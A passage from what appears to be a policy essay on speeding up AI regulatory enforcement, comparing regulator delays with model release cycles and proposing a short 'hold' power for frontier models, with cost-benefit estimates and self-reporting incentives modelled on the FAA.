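| Former employee's report to revocation request, in the hypothetical case | 238 days | 3.9 times |
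| Fukushima accident to the NRC's license orders | 1 year | 8 times |
| Millstone order, from start to finish | More than 2 years | More than 64 times |

A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The trend could also slow. But if it continues for even a year, a regulator that takes months to prove a breach will usually be arguing about a model the developer has already replaced.

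A sanction should therefore cover the developer's current and future models, so that the regulator does not have to prove its case again for each one. Some of the delay is also avoidable. Italy gave OpenAI 20 days to report back in 2023, and the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models within hours, although it explained itself badly. The Commission could have sent its questions about the break-ins in August, when it gained the power to fine companies that refused to answer.

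### A fast power beside the slow sequence

After the door plug accident of January 2024, the FAA used both a fast power and a slow one. The day after the panel blew out, it grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, which did not require it to decide who was at fault. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure, and each plane could fly again once it passed. The FAA announced the production cap the same day, but the cap did not delay the return of safe aircraft. The agency did not propose a fine until September 2025.

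An AI regulator could have the power to order a short hold if a listed warning sign appeared, stopping one model or one kind of test for up to three weeks while outsiders examined it. A hold would not be a penalty or a finding of fault, so the regulator would have to show only that the sign had occurred. To go further, it would have to follow the ordinary sequence of sanctions or prove an emergency. The FRONTIER Act has only the emergency route, though it would alert officials early by requiring an outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

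Some holds will be false alarms. Suppose 30 frontier models come out each year and the regulator wrongly holds one in 20. That makes one or two needless holds a year, at an average annual cost of about $600 million. If holds also prevent 90% of disasters, and each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, they save an expected $27 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected savings fall to $270 million a year, less than the needless holds cost.

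Needless holds would also weaken political support for the regulator, and a company that expects one will be tempted to hide the warning sign. To encourage reporting, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI developer that reported its own warning sign could likewise face a hold but no fine, while one that concealed it would face both. This would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because a hold would still cost the honest company money.

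The government could compensate companies for holds that turned out to be unnecessary, but a small agency that risked a $210 million bill each time would seldom use the power. Paying only for the tests would be a better compromise. Officials might also renew holds repeatedly to avoid the harder work of proving a violation, so the law should allow one hold per warning sign and require court approval for any extension.

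In the hypothetical case, the test logs confirmed on 22 March what the former employee had reported. If the regulator had ordered a hold that day, the untested model would have been on sale for 44 days instead of 140. The company would have lost up to $210 million in profit during the tests, and the regulator could still have imposed the fine on 2 May.
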